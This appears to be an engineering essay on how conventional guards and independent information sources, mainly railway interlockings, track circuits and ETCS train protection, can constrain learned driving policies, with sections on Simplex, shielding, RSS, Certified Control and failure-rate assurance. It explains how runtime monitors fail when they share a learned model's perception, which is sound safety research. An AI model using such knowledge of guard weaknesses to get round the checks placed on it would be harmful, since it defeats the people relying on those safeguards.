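# Non-Learned Information Channels as Safeguards Around Learned AI Policies: Railway Signalling and Its Limits

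## Background: learned policies, failure rates and automated trains

A non-learned channel is a source of facts, limits or permissions that reaches a machine without passing through any trained model. Railway signalling is the oldest large example. For over a century, equipment beside and between the rails has detected trains, locked junctions and set how far each driver may go. Engineers are now building trains in which software with learned components replaces the driver, which raises the question of how much of the software's behaviour the signalling can still limit.

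Between June and September 2025, the Dutch operator NS ran an automated passenger train fitted with cameras between Hengelo and Enschede, on 8 km of double track with a speed limit of 125 km/h. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automated runs over about 392 km, without passengers and with a safety driver on board.

To take the train safely across a junction, its control system has to determine whether the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another) are in position and locked, whether there is another train beyond them, and whether some other train already has permission to cross. It also has to determine the speed limit through the curve and whether anyone is standing on the track.

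Cameras are the natural source for the last answer, since an ordinary line has no equipment that detects people, but they are a poor source for most of the others. In daylight yard tests with the train stationary, the Dutch system detected people at 50 to 70 metres and other trains at 70 to 90 metres. A train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 600 metres to stop from 125 km/h, so a camera with the Dutch system's range would detect a train beyond the junction far too late. No camera could detect the permission already given to another train, because that permission is a state of the signalling logic and its only visible trace is the colour of a signal.

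The Dutch train depended on that visible trace because no shunting yard in the Netherlands has ETCS, the European Train Control System, which sends permissions to the train as data. The train's perception system had to recognise the lineside signals instead. The permission came from conventional signalling equipment but passed through image recognition before reaching the brakes. If a trained model does the recognising, the channel is no longer non-learned.

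### Policies, guards and channels

A learned policy is a system that chooses actions by rules it acquired in training rather than rules written by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, split systems of this kind into two parts, either of which can be learned. The perception part turns sensor data into a model of the immediate surroundings, such as where the other vehicles are and what the signal shows. The action part uses that model to choose and carry out an action. On the Dutch train, a trained model recognised people, trains and buffer stops, but the reaction followed zones that engineers had configured in advance. An object on the track or within half a metre of it stopped the train, and one up to 1.5 metres away slowed it. The train therefore combined learned perception with a largely hand-written policy, and a system trained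 end to end would be a harder case.

A guard is a component that can block or override the policy's action. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a guidance system takes over if it strays. Both are conventional systems that contain no AI. The guard works because it has its own source for the drone's position. If it relied on the same learned perception as the policy, a perception error could give both the wrong position.

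The main use of a non-learned channel is to supply a guard with such facts. The definition rules out only errors that come from training, so the channel can still be wrong when a sensor fails or a speed table goes out of date.

What a channel can supply falls under three headings, and they behave differently enough to be worth keeping apart.

- **The state of the world.** Is this stretch of track occupied? A track circuit, which runs a current through the rails, answers this when a train's wheels short the circuit. Perception could in principle answer the same question, only less reliably or too late.
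- **Permissions.** How far may this train go? The railway term is movement authority: permission for one train to run as far as a stated point and no further. An empty track is not a permission. Two trains can approach the same empty junction, and the cameras on both can correctly report it clear.
- **Fixed data.** What is the speed limit here, and how steep is the slope? Someone surveyed this in advance, and the train only has to look it up.

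The Czech test railcar EDITA combines all of these with learned-style perception. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes its test programme on a regional line of about 20 km. ETCS supplies the movement authority, and an on-board repository holds gradients, speed restrictions, level crossing positions and the timetable. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser, scan for hazards that neither source records, such as a car on an unprotected crossing or livestock near the track. The design keeps every acceleration and braking command within the ETCS limits.

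A train must know where it is before it can look anything up in fixed data, because even a correct speed table gives the wrong limit for a wrong position. ETCS works out position mainly from the distance travelled since the last balise, a transponder mounted between the rails. Gurnik and colleagues think this may not be enough for driverless running, so they add satellite navigation and inertial sensors.

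### Tolerable failure rates and the SIL scale

European rail engineers state how reliable a safety function must be as a tolerable failure rate, the highest number of dangerous failures per hour they will accept. The starting figure depends on how bad the resulting accident could be. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025) analyses the functions of driverless trains for the EU's rail research programme. It starts from 1E-9 failures an hour, or one in a billion hours, where a failure could kill many people, and 1E-7 where it could kill someone but would affect very few. Both figures come from EU regulation. The paper adds 1E-6 for accidents that injure without killing and 1E-5 for those that might cause a minor injury.

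Each rate corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL). The last column below is calculated by division for a single piece of equipment that runs continuously.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 1E-9 to below 1E-8 | 11,000 to 115,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1E-8 to below 1E-7 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 1E-7 to below 1E-6 | 110 to 1,100 years |
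| SIL 1 | 1E-6 to below 1E-5 | 11 to 110 years |
| Basic Integrity | 1E-5 or more | 11 years or less |

The starting figure assumes that nothing else would prevent an accident if the function failed. Foreste and Viacava relax it wherever something outside the function would prevent the accident, such as another technical system, a member of staff or the terrain. For example, if the holding brake fails to engage at a platform, the train rolls away only if the track slopes.

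Suppose, for illustration, that a fault in the driving software could cause a collision, so the target rate is 1E-9 an hour. If a separate system stops the train in all but one in a thousand such cases, the software may fail 1E-6 times an hour, because 1E-6 × 1E-3 = 1E-9, and its requirement drops from SIL 4 to SIL 1. This lower requirement is the main reason for putting a guard around a learned policy. The calculation is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the software fails than at other times.

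### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testers cannot feasibly check the strictest failure-rate requirements by running a system and counting its failures. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is about 50%.

That figure follows if failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ and every value of λ has equal weight beforehand. The chance of surviving n hours is e^(−λn), which integrates over all λ to 1/n. For 2n hours the integral is 1/(2n). Dividing the second integral by the first gives one half.

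Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once brings this down to something over a century. The Dutch train logged 9 hours 45 minutes of automated running. Had every minute been free of failures, the rule would give even odds for the next 9 hours 45 minutes. (Braakman and colleagues set out to show that the technology could work at all, and claim no failure rate.)

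Even modest failure-rate targets are hard to verify by testing. The tests have to be a random sample of real operating conditions, the testers need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and the future has to resemble the past. A software update puts that last assumption in doubt, and retraining a model presumably does too.

Signalling equipment has been in service long enough to try estimating its failure rate from service records. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) added up the service hours of SIL 4 equipment with published figures, which covered four makes of interlocking and the ETCS units on trains. The total was 7.1E8 equipment-hours, with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure. Because an accident-free record doesn't show that the rate is zero, Short assumed one accident, which gives a rate of 1.4E-9 accidents per hour.

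But SIL is about unsafe failures, and most of those hurt nobody. To estimate unsafe failures from accidents, Short borrowed a ratio from British trains that had passed red signals, where roughly one dangerous incident in 500 led to an accident. Allowing a range of 100 to 1,000 incidents per accident, the record supports a claim of only 1E-7 to 1E-6 unsafe failures an hour, which is SIL 2, although the equipment was built to SIL 4. The ratio is a rough analogy, and the count left out much equipment. With a guess at the missing units, Short's estimate falls to about 1E-8, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. The equipment may well meet SIL 4, but decades of service had not proved it.

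The label therefore has to rest on something other than counting failures. Short points out that SIL mainly requires working methods that guard against design errors, including software bugs, and that there is no accepted way to calculate a failure rate from those methods. The link between the methods and failure rates began as expert opinion.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how, for conventional systems, examining the design makes up for the shortage of test hours. Engineers analyse the hazards, specify what the system must do, check the implementation against that specification, and set out the whole argument for others to challenge. If this leaves them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then by conservative Bayesian inference, n failure-free hours of testing support a forecast of about 10n more, instead of just n.

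Testing can be shortened further if it doesn't have to cover the whole billion hours on the first day. A new type of aircraft or signalling unit starts with few copies in service, and its first year might amount to 1E5 hours. With the tenfold multiplier, 1E4 hours of testing will cover that, which ten copies can complete in about six weeks. The first year's service then supports the forecast for the second, and so on as the fleet grows, though early users still carry more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Koopman, another safety researcher, objects to it where it rests on tests and mileage alone, but accepts it where there is good prior reason to expect no faults.

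Learned components lack that prior reason. Training sets millions or billions of weights, and nobody can yet read them and explain why the system will behave properly in a new situation. Without the design argument, testers lose the tenfold multiplier and return to even odds. When Bloomfield and Rushby revised their report in June 2025, they knew of the progress in matching clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judged it well short of what assurance requires. For critical uses, they prefer to place little trust in the learned component and apply the proof to a conventional guard.

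### Who does what on a railway

Railways already have guards of that kind in the interlocking and automatic train protection (ATP). The interlocking is the signalling logic that lets a train proceed only over a route proved set, locked and clear. ATP brakes a train that would exceed its speed limit or its movement authority, and ETCS is its standard European form. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within the limits that ATP enforces. A learned policy that takes over the driving replaces ATO or the human driver, and the interlocking and ATP can stay as they are.

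The grade of automation (GoA) determines how much of the remaining work machines do. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), an international standard for urban lines, covers grades 1 to 4, and main-line engineers use the same scale. The table follows the breakdown in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), which includes a grade 0 for driving on sight.

| Task | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
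| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe route and separation (interlocking) | Human | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed (ATP) | Human | System | System | System | System |
| Traction and braking (ATO) | Human | Human | System | System | System |
| Watching the track for people and obstacles | Human | Human | Human | System | System |
| Doors and boarding | Human | Human | Human | Human | System |
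| Emergencies and breakdowns | Human | Human | Human | Human | System |

Real trains differ slightly from this description. Foreste and Viacava note that doors can be automatic from GoA2 upwards, and they define GoA4 as having no one on board who is competent to operate the train.

The big step is from GoA2 to GoA3, when the driver leaves and a machine takes over watching the track. Metros took that step long ago. Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines* puts the length of GoA4 lines at 1,686 km in 2023, citing a study by the International Association of Public Transport. But metros run in closed environments, so there is much less to watch for than on a regional railway, which has level crossings, animals and no fence. Foreste and Viacava looked for an existing system, including driverless metros, whose safety case they could reuse for any of the hazards they had identified, but found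 none similar enough.

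## Separate logic and separate information

A guard needs logic to decide whether an action is safe, and information for the logic to work on. Engineers can write the logic by hand, keep it short and prove it correct. But if the information comes from the learned model that the guard is supposed to check, the proof doesn't address the main danger, which is that the information is wrong. Suppose a car's perception system leaves a pedestrian off its list of detected objects. Even a fully verified guard that relies on the same list will let the car drive on.

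Separation between a guard and a model has roughly three grades. With *shared conclusions*, the guard uses the model's interpretation of its surroundings, such as a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. With *shared sensors*, the guard processes the same raw measurements with its own conventional software. This protects it from the model's errors of interpretation, but a dirty lens or a blind spot still affects both. With its *own source*, the guard gets its information from equipment that the model does not rely on, as ATP does when it enforces a movement authority.

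Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. They call a system assuredly guarded if its guard is assured and uses no AI, and unassuredly guarded if any part of the guard depends on AI, usually for perception.

A guard's grade depends on its installation as much as on its design. Some well-known guards could have any of the three grades, depending on what someone connects to their inputs.

### Simplex, runtime assurance and shielding

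The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped to develop, runs two controllers in parallel: a complex one that performs well and may contain neural networks, and a simple, conservatively built one. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the designer first identifies the system's safe states, then a smaller recovery region within them from which the simple controller can always take over and keep the system safe. The complex controller stays in charge until the system reaches the edge of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 uses a related scheme, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

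This works well when instruments measure the state directly, as they do for an aircraft's speed and altitude. The state of a self-driving car also includes the road layout and everything on the road, which must be interpreted from images. In the standard form of Simplex, that interpretation happens before the data reaches the safety controller. If a neural network does it, the safety controller relies on the same interpretation as the controller it is meant to back up.

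Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system's behaviour while it operates. The advantage of runtime assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby explain, is that the check has to succeed only in the circumstances that arise, whereas a proof about the design has to cover every circumstance in advance. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach. The guard on the drone confined to a block of airspace has its own source of information.

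Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield beforehand from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, the system chooses an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. An algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe, so it also works on a policy that has finished training.

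The running example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to 99, the highest safe level in the design.

Now suppose that a camera and a trained model, rather than a float gauge, measure the level and report 90 litres when the tank holds 96. The shield lets the valve open and the tank can overflow, although every step of the logic is correct.

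The shield's guarantee also depends on the coarse model of the environment. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the calculation would be wrong even with a perfect gauge. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that removes this problem for simulated grid worlds. The tool generates the model automatically from the world in which the agent trains, which nobody can do for a real street.

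### A correct rule with a wrong distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from principles such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and turn them into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

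d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where a negative result counts as zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes only at b_min. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

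Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software library for RSS, suggests a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe gap is 20 + 1.75 + 69.03 − 25, or about 65.8 metres.

If the true gap is 60 metres and the rule is given that figure, it correctly classes the situation as dangerous, and the rear car must start braking within a second. If perception overestimates the gap as 70 metres, the same rule classes the situation as safe, and the car may hold its speed or accelerate.

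Then the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 25 metres further on, 85 metres from where the rear car was at that moment. In the worst case that the formula allows for, the rear car needs 90.8 metres to stop, so it hits the front car at almost 25 km/h. If the gap had really been 70 metres, the rear car would have stopped 4 metres short.

Intel's RSS library takes the world model as an input, so when a learned system builds that model, RSS relies on that system's conclusions. This isn't a fault in the rule itself, which *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies.

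*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends the formula, recommends adding some distance in case the sensors are slightly off. An extra 10 metres would have given the right result here. But no margin helps if perception misses the front car altogether, because then there is no gap to compare with the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect most of the dangerous perception errors to come from missed objects rather than bad measurements.

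The braking values are also information. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a safe following distance is very different on an icy hill than on flat, dry pavement, and that few people would want a car that always assumed ice. They propose dividing conditions into narrow classes and proving a distance for each, which leaves the risk that the car picks the wrong class.

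### Checking the evidence instead of the conclusion

An obvious remedy is to give the guard simple perception of its own. Jackson and colleagues liked this idea at first but concluded that it wouldn't work for cars. They wanted a monitor that was small enough to verify, intervened only when necessary, and prevented collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. In falling snow, however, lidar picks up reflections from snowflakes, and a monitor that treats them all as obstacles will keep braking on an empty road. A crude filter may remove a real obstacle along with the snow, and one good enough to avoid this may be too complicated to verify.

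Certified Control, their alternative, leaves the filtering to the complex controller and has the monitor check the result. Along with each proposed action, the controller has to submit a certificate containing lidar points that show the road to be clear. The lidar unit signs its measurements, so the controller can select points but can't invent them. The monitor then checks that:

- every point lies at or beyond the car's stopping distance;
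- the points span the full width and height of the lane;
- the spaces between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Each point is evidence of a clear line from the lidar to where the beam reflected. If all three checks pass, nothing wider and taller than the permitted spaces can be standing within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked some of the beams.

The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with confetti for snow. The controller discarded the points that came from confetti, but enough others remained for the monitor to accept the certificate. The team then altered the controller to discard points from thin plastic cables too, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a hole in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it. This improves on shared conclusions because a filtering error that would have deleted the branch from a list of objects stopped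 the car instead.

The monitor took 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct by hand, against 2,162 for the controller. (The ratio flatters the method a little, since all but 98 of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries.)

The monitor still depends on the lidar. It can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall but very thin object. Certified Control also assumes that the controller can back its decisions with evidence of this kind, which is difficult for a single network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands.

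The table shows where each design falls when a learned system does the perceiving.

| Design | What the guard reads | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex on a self-driving car | Road layout and obstacles, already interpreted | Shared conclusions |
| RSS | Positions and speeds from the world model | Shared conclusions |
| Shielding | Labels describing the current state | Depends on what produces the labels |
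| Certified Control | Signed lidar points selected by the controller | Shared sensors |
| Emergency braking with a dedicated radar | Radar echoes | Own source |
| Drone confined to a block of airspace | Position from conventional navigation | Own source |
| ATP using ETCS | Movement authority, speed limits, distance travelled | Own source |

### The argument for an outside channel

The case for giving a guard its own source can be set out in six premises:

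1. Nobody can show that the learned perception is reliable enough for the hazard in question.
2. A guard that relies on this perception inherits its errors.
3. Engineers can define the hazard using facts that other equipment reports.
4. They can show that this equipment and its data are reliable enough.
5. The equipment's failures are not tied to those of the learned system.
6. There is a safe action that the guard can force in time.

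If all six hold, the guard can keep the hazard within its tolerable rate even when the learned policy behaves badly, and nobody has to understand the policy to know this.

The accident in Arizona in March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road, illustrates premise 2. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing the classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted the victim's path. A guard that relied on this software's output would have had no correct path to check either. Certified Control shows that the premise is weaker for guards with shared sensors, because some perception errors cause only an unnecessary stop.

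Premise 3 is where I would expect most proposals outside railways to fail.

 

A movement authority specifies exactly how far a train may go, and a navigation system can report whether a drone has left its airspace, but no equipment reports that a pedestrian is about to step off a kerb. Sometimes the operator can change the job so that the premise holds. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of in traffic, which in effect makes it a railway.

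Engineers can also define the hazard wrongly. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft accidents involving such systems to faulty requirements, and none to a failure to verify the software against them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. A guard with perfect logic and its own source of information would have the same weakness if its designers left out a hazard.

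### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how to make such systems safe. They favour the dependability view, in which designers put conventional guards around a neural network instead of trusting it, because nobody fully understands it. The trustworthiness view is that careful training, analysis and testing can justify some reliance on the network itself.

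The best evidence for dependability is the record of conventional engineering. Aircraft software developers meet extremely strict targets mostly through code reviews, static analysis and testing, and they can do so because they know what each part of the software is for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) worry in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that as AI takes over more of a system, attention shifts from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe, which they consider intractable for opaque models.

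The trustworthiness view is strongest where simple guards detect too little. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking helped to some extent when a car was about to run into the back of another, but it did nothing to prevent side-on crashes at junctions. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and in most of these a collision guard has nothing to react to. With better perception, a car could also detect hazards earlier and slow gently instead of braking hard.

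One way for supporters of this view to answer premise 1 is to question the target. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that 275 million miles of driving would give 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and a large fleet can cover that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a rate a thousand times lower than the human one, which they estimate would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. The problem of software updates remains with either target.

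Another answer is to divide the task. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough, instead of 1 billion, provided the systems' errors are nearly independent.

A third answer is to adapt conventional assurance to training. Developers would identify the hazards, write requirements for perception, and collect training data that covers them all. Bloomfield and Rushby report in their 2025 revision that several groups are working on this. They welcome it as good practice but don't think it amounts to assurance. Methods that prove a network robust against small changes in its input have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector, and a robust network can still be wrong about what is in front of it.

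Work from 2026 on checking actions leaves perception aside, so it doesn't settle the dispute. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), for example, takes the states of the two vehicles as given when it calculates safety distances.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need learned perception, and that both views are therefore needed. Their *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) describes a car with three layers. The main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A second learned system, placed between these two, has a different, more cautious picture of the road and changes lanes early as a precaution.

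That middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate. It doesn't have to guarantee safety, so modest confidence in it is enough. The disagreement over premise 1 is therefore largely about degree. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with failure rates of around 1E-3 and strong assurance with 1E-9, and a learned component might plausibly meet the first standard without coming near the second.

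In the layered car, the strong guarantee comes entirely from the emergency brake and covers only hazards the brake can detect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding more simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a selector to switch between them. They expect the selector will probably need machine learning too, though for a much easier task than driving.

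## How an interlocking grants permission to move

Before ATP can hold a train to its movement authority, a separate system, the interlocking, must establish that the authority is safe to give. The interlocking works from simple electrical reports rather than camera images, such as a report that a section of track is clear or that a set of points lies to the left.

### Detecting trains with a current

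The classic train detector is the track circuit. Engineers divide the line into sections with insulated joints. They connect a low-voltage supply across the two rails at one end of each section and a relay at the other. The relay is an electromagnet that holds a set of contacts closed while current flows through it. When the section is empty, current runs along one rail, through the relay and back along the other rail, and the closed contacts indicate that the section is clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles provide a much easier path for the current between the rails, so the relay loses its current and the contacts open, indicating that the section is occupied.

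A broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect as a train. A snapped rail does too, because the supply and the relay sit at opposite ends of the section. The American inventor William Robinson built his first full-sized installation, in Pennsylvania, with a circuit that was unpowered while the track was empty, so a broken wire looked the same as a clear line. In 1872 he replaced it with the closed circuit described above.

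A track circuit must be energised to report "clear" because a false "clear" is the dangerous error. Power supplies and wires fail fairly often, whereas current seldom appears in a circuit by accident. If losing power always means "occupied", the common faults delay trains instead of endangering them. Signals follow the same fail-safe principle, as a relay must be energised before the green light can come on.

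The principle makes wrong-side failures rare, but it can't rule them out. Rust or fallen leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, and a stray wire can feed a relay that should be off. In one type of relay, a washer slipped off and jammed the contacts closed. Designers deal with such cases one at a time. They make contacts from carbon and silver, which are less likely to weld together, and they switch both the positive and the negative side of important circuits, so that a false green would take two stray wires. One section can also stop detecting a short, fast train before the next section starts to, so engineers may delay the first section's return to "clear" by a second or two.

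Axle counters do the same job without using the rails as wires. A sensor at each end of the section counts passing axles, and the order in which its two detecting elements respond gives the train's direction. If 32 axles enter and 24 leave, the section stays occupied, perhaps because two carriages have broken away. Rust on the rails doesn't affect an axle counter, but it can't detect a broken rail. It also loses its stored count in a power cut, and then has to treat the section as occupied until staff establish that it is empty.

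Points need their own detection because a command to move them doesn't prove that they moved. Contacts linked to the movable rails confirm "left" or "right" only when the rails have reached that position. If the points stick halfway, the contacts confirm neither position, and any signal that depends on those points stays red.

### Setting a route

A route is the stretch of track from one signal to the next. The British Department of the Environment (1973) described how a signaller set one from the control panel at Trent, in its report on a collision at Lenton South Junction in Nottingham. Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, give the equivalent steps for the computer interlocking at Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. Between them, the two accounts give this sequence:

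1. The signaller requests a route, at Trent by pressing a button at its first signal and another at its last.
2. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route has already claimed any of the track or points. If one has, it refuses the request.
3. It locks the route, so that no later request can claim the same equipment, and commands the points to move.
4. It compares the detected position of each set of points with the command.
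5. It checks that every track section the route requires is clear.
6. The signal at the start of the route changes to green or another "proceed" indication.
7. The route stays locked while the train approaches and passes over it.
8. The locks release behind the train as it clears each section.

Step 7 includes a precaution called approach locking. If the signaller puts the signal back to red when a train is already too close to stop, the points beyond the signal must stay locked so that they can't move in front of the train or underneath it. At Trent, the route stayed locked for two minutes after the signal went back to red. A train at the line's limit of 80 miles an hour would cover about 4.3 km in that time, so it would either have stopped at the signal or have passed it with the route still locked.

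The normal release, in step 8, requires track circuits along the route to become occupied and then clear in the right order, so the signaller doesn't have to judge whether the train has gone.

At Lenton in December 1971, the signaller had set a route for a coal train and was holding a parcels train at a red signal. The parcels train passed the signal and hit the coal train head-on, killing three railwaymen. An interlocking can keep a signal at red, but stopping a train that passes the signal requires equipment on the train.

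### Two routes to the same track

Engineers list the conditions for each route in a control table, also called an interlocking table. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (2014) describes checking such tables for the State Railway of Thailand. It notes that the table also serves as a legal agreement between the railway and its contractors.

*Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) uses a layout small enough to work through by hand. A line divides at points 21 into two tracks, which join again at points 22. Signal 21 controls entry from one end and signal 22 from the other. The table below lists the paper's conditions for sending a train from signal 21 onto track 1, and the conditions that follow from the same rules for a train coming the other way.

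| Condition | Route A: signal 21 to track 1 | Route B: signal 22 to track 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points in position | Points 21 right | Points 22 left |
| Sections clear | Points 21 and track 1 | Points 22 and track 1 |
| Routes not locked | Route B, and any other route over points 21 | Route A, and any other route over points 22 |

Suppose the layout is empty and a train is approaching from each end. The signaller requests route A. Every condition holds, so the interlocking locks the route and signal 21 turns green. The signaller then requests route B by mistake. Points 22 are free and track 1 is still clear, so only the condition in the last row of the table blocks the request.

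Once the first train is standing on track 1, route A can release, and the last row no longer blocks route B. By then the track circuit shows track 1 as occupied, so the second row blocks route B instead. Detection has replaced the lock as the train's protection, which is safe only if the lock never releases before the track circuit detects the train.

Eriksson also shows what happens when an engineer forgets a condition. If the check on track 1 is deleted from the logic for signal 21, a solver finds a case where the signal is green and the points lead to track 1 while a train is standing there.

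### From metal bars to voting computers

The first interlockings enforced these rules mechanically. As *Principles of Interlocking* explains, each lever in the signal box moved a notched blade. Pulling one lever pushed a metal piece into a notch in the blade of any conflicting lever, so that lever couldn't move. The lock had to engage at the start of the lever's travel and release only at the end. Otherwise two signallers could pull conflicting levers partway at the same time. Software has a similar problem, and Busard and colleagues find that errors caused by simultaneous requests are much harder to catch than a missing condition.

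Relays later replaced the bars, and software began to replace the relays in the 1980s. The British design, Solid State Interlocking, runs a loop that reads the inputs, works out the responses and sends commands to the equipment. Every site runs the same core program with its own data, and that data is in practice a program written by signalling engineers.

A processor can fail in ways that a metal bar can't, and its failure won't necessarily turn the signal red. A common safeguard is two-out-of-three voting, in which three processors run the same program on the same inputs and a command takes effect only if at least two of them agree on it. If each processor has an independent chance p of producing a wrong command in a given cycle, the chance that at least two are wrong in that cycle is 3p² − 2p³. For p of one in a million, that is about three in a trillion.

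Voting gives no protection against a mistake in the site data. All three processors will compute the same wrong answer and agree on it.

### Proving that the logic never allows a conflict

There are too many combinations of trains, points and requests for testing to cover the site data either, but a proof can cover them. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that the European standard for railway software recommends formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) for functions at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Formal methods are among the working methods that a SIL is based on.

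Busard and colleagues used model checking, in which a program works out every state the system can reach and tests each one against a list of rules. They translated the Namêche data into a model automatically and added two simulated trains. They wrote the rules by hand from the track plan, so that an error in the data wouldn't carry over into the rules meant to catch it. The rules included that two conflicting routes are never set at the same time and that points never move under a train. The checker found the errors the team planted in the data, such as a missing lock on one section that let the two simulated trains collide.

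The number of states grows explosively with the size of the station. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, avoid listing them by using induction. Their tool, SafeCap, proves two things about each rule:

- the rule holds when the system starts up;
- if the rule holds before any single update of the system, it holds afterwards.

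Together these imply that the rule holds in every reachable state. A typical British interlocking has up to about 2^2,000 potential states but only around 10,000 possible updates. Checking each update against some 50 rules takes roughly 500,000 small proofs, and SafeCap does nearly all of them automatically. The slowest of three recent projects, with 190 routes, took 265 seconds.

Induction produces some false alarms, because the "before" state in a proof may be one that the real system never reaches. Engineers have to sort these from the real errors. By 2021 they had run SafeCap on 26 British interlockings, and in the trials it consistently found known errors in minutes, where manual checking took weeks. At that point it still supplemented manual checks. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) extends the proof to every configuration of a system at once, and its test cases include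 railway signal control.

None of this proves that trains will not collide. Iliasov and colleagues call proving that in the strictest sense "almost hopeless", because drivers misjudge their braking and some trains have to share a platform or couple together. SafeCap instead checks the data against established signalling principles. Busard and colleagues check for collisions directly, but only between simulated trains that always obey the signals.

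| Statement | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The logic never sets two conflicting routes together | Proved |
| The logic never commands points to move unless the sections over them read clear | Proved |
| A section that reads clear is empty | Assumed; rests on track circuits or axle counters |
| Each input is wired to the equipment named in the data | Assumed; rests on installation and testing |
| The track and signals match the plan | Assumed; rests on installation and testing |
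| The processors run the program correctly | Assumed; rests on a separate safety case for the hardware |
| The signalling principles are sufficient | Assumed; rests on expert review and long experience |
| Trains stop at red signals | Assumed; rests on the driver or ATP |

A proof of safety also doesn't show that trains will ever move. Eriksson points out that an interlocking whose signal is permanently red could be proved safe.

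### Hull Paragon, 1927

On the morning of 14 February 1927, a train leaving Hull Paragon station for Scarborough collided head-on with one arriving from Withernsea. Twelve passengers died. The station had a mechanical interlocking with nearly every safety device of the time, and no reported fault in its locking contributed to the accident.

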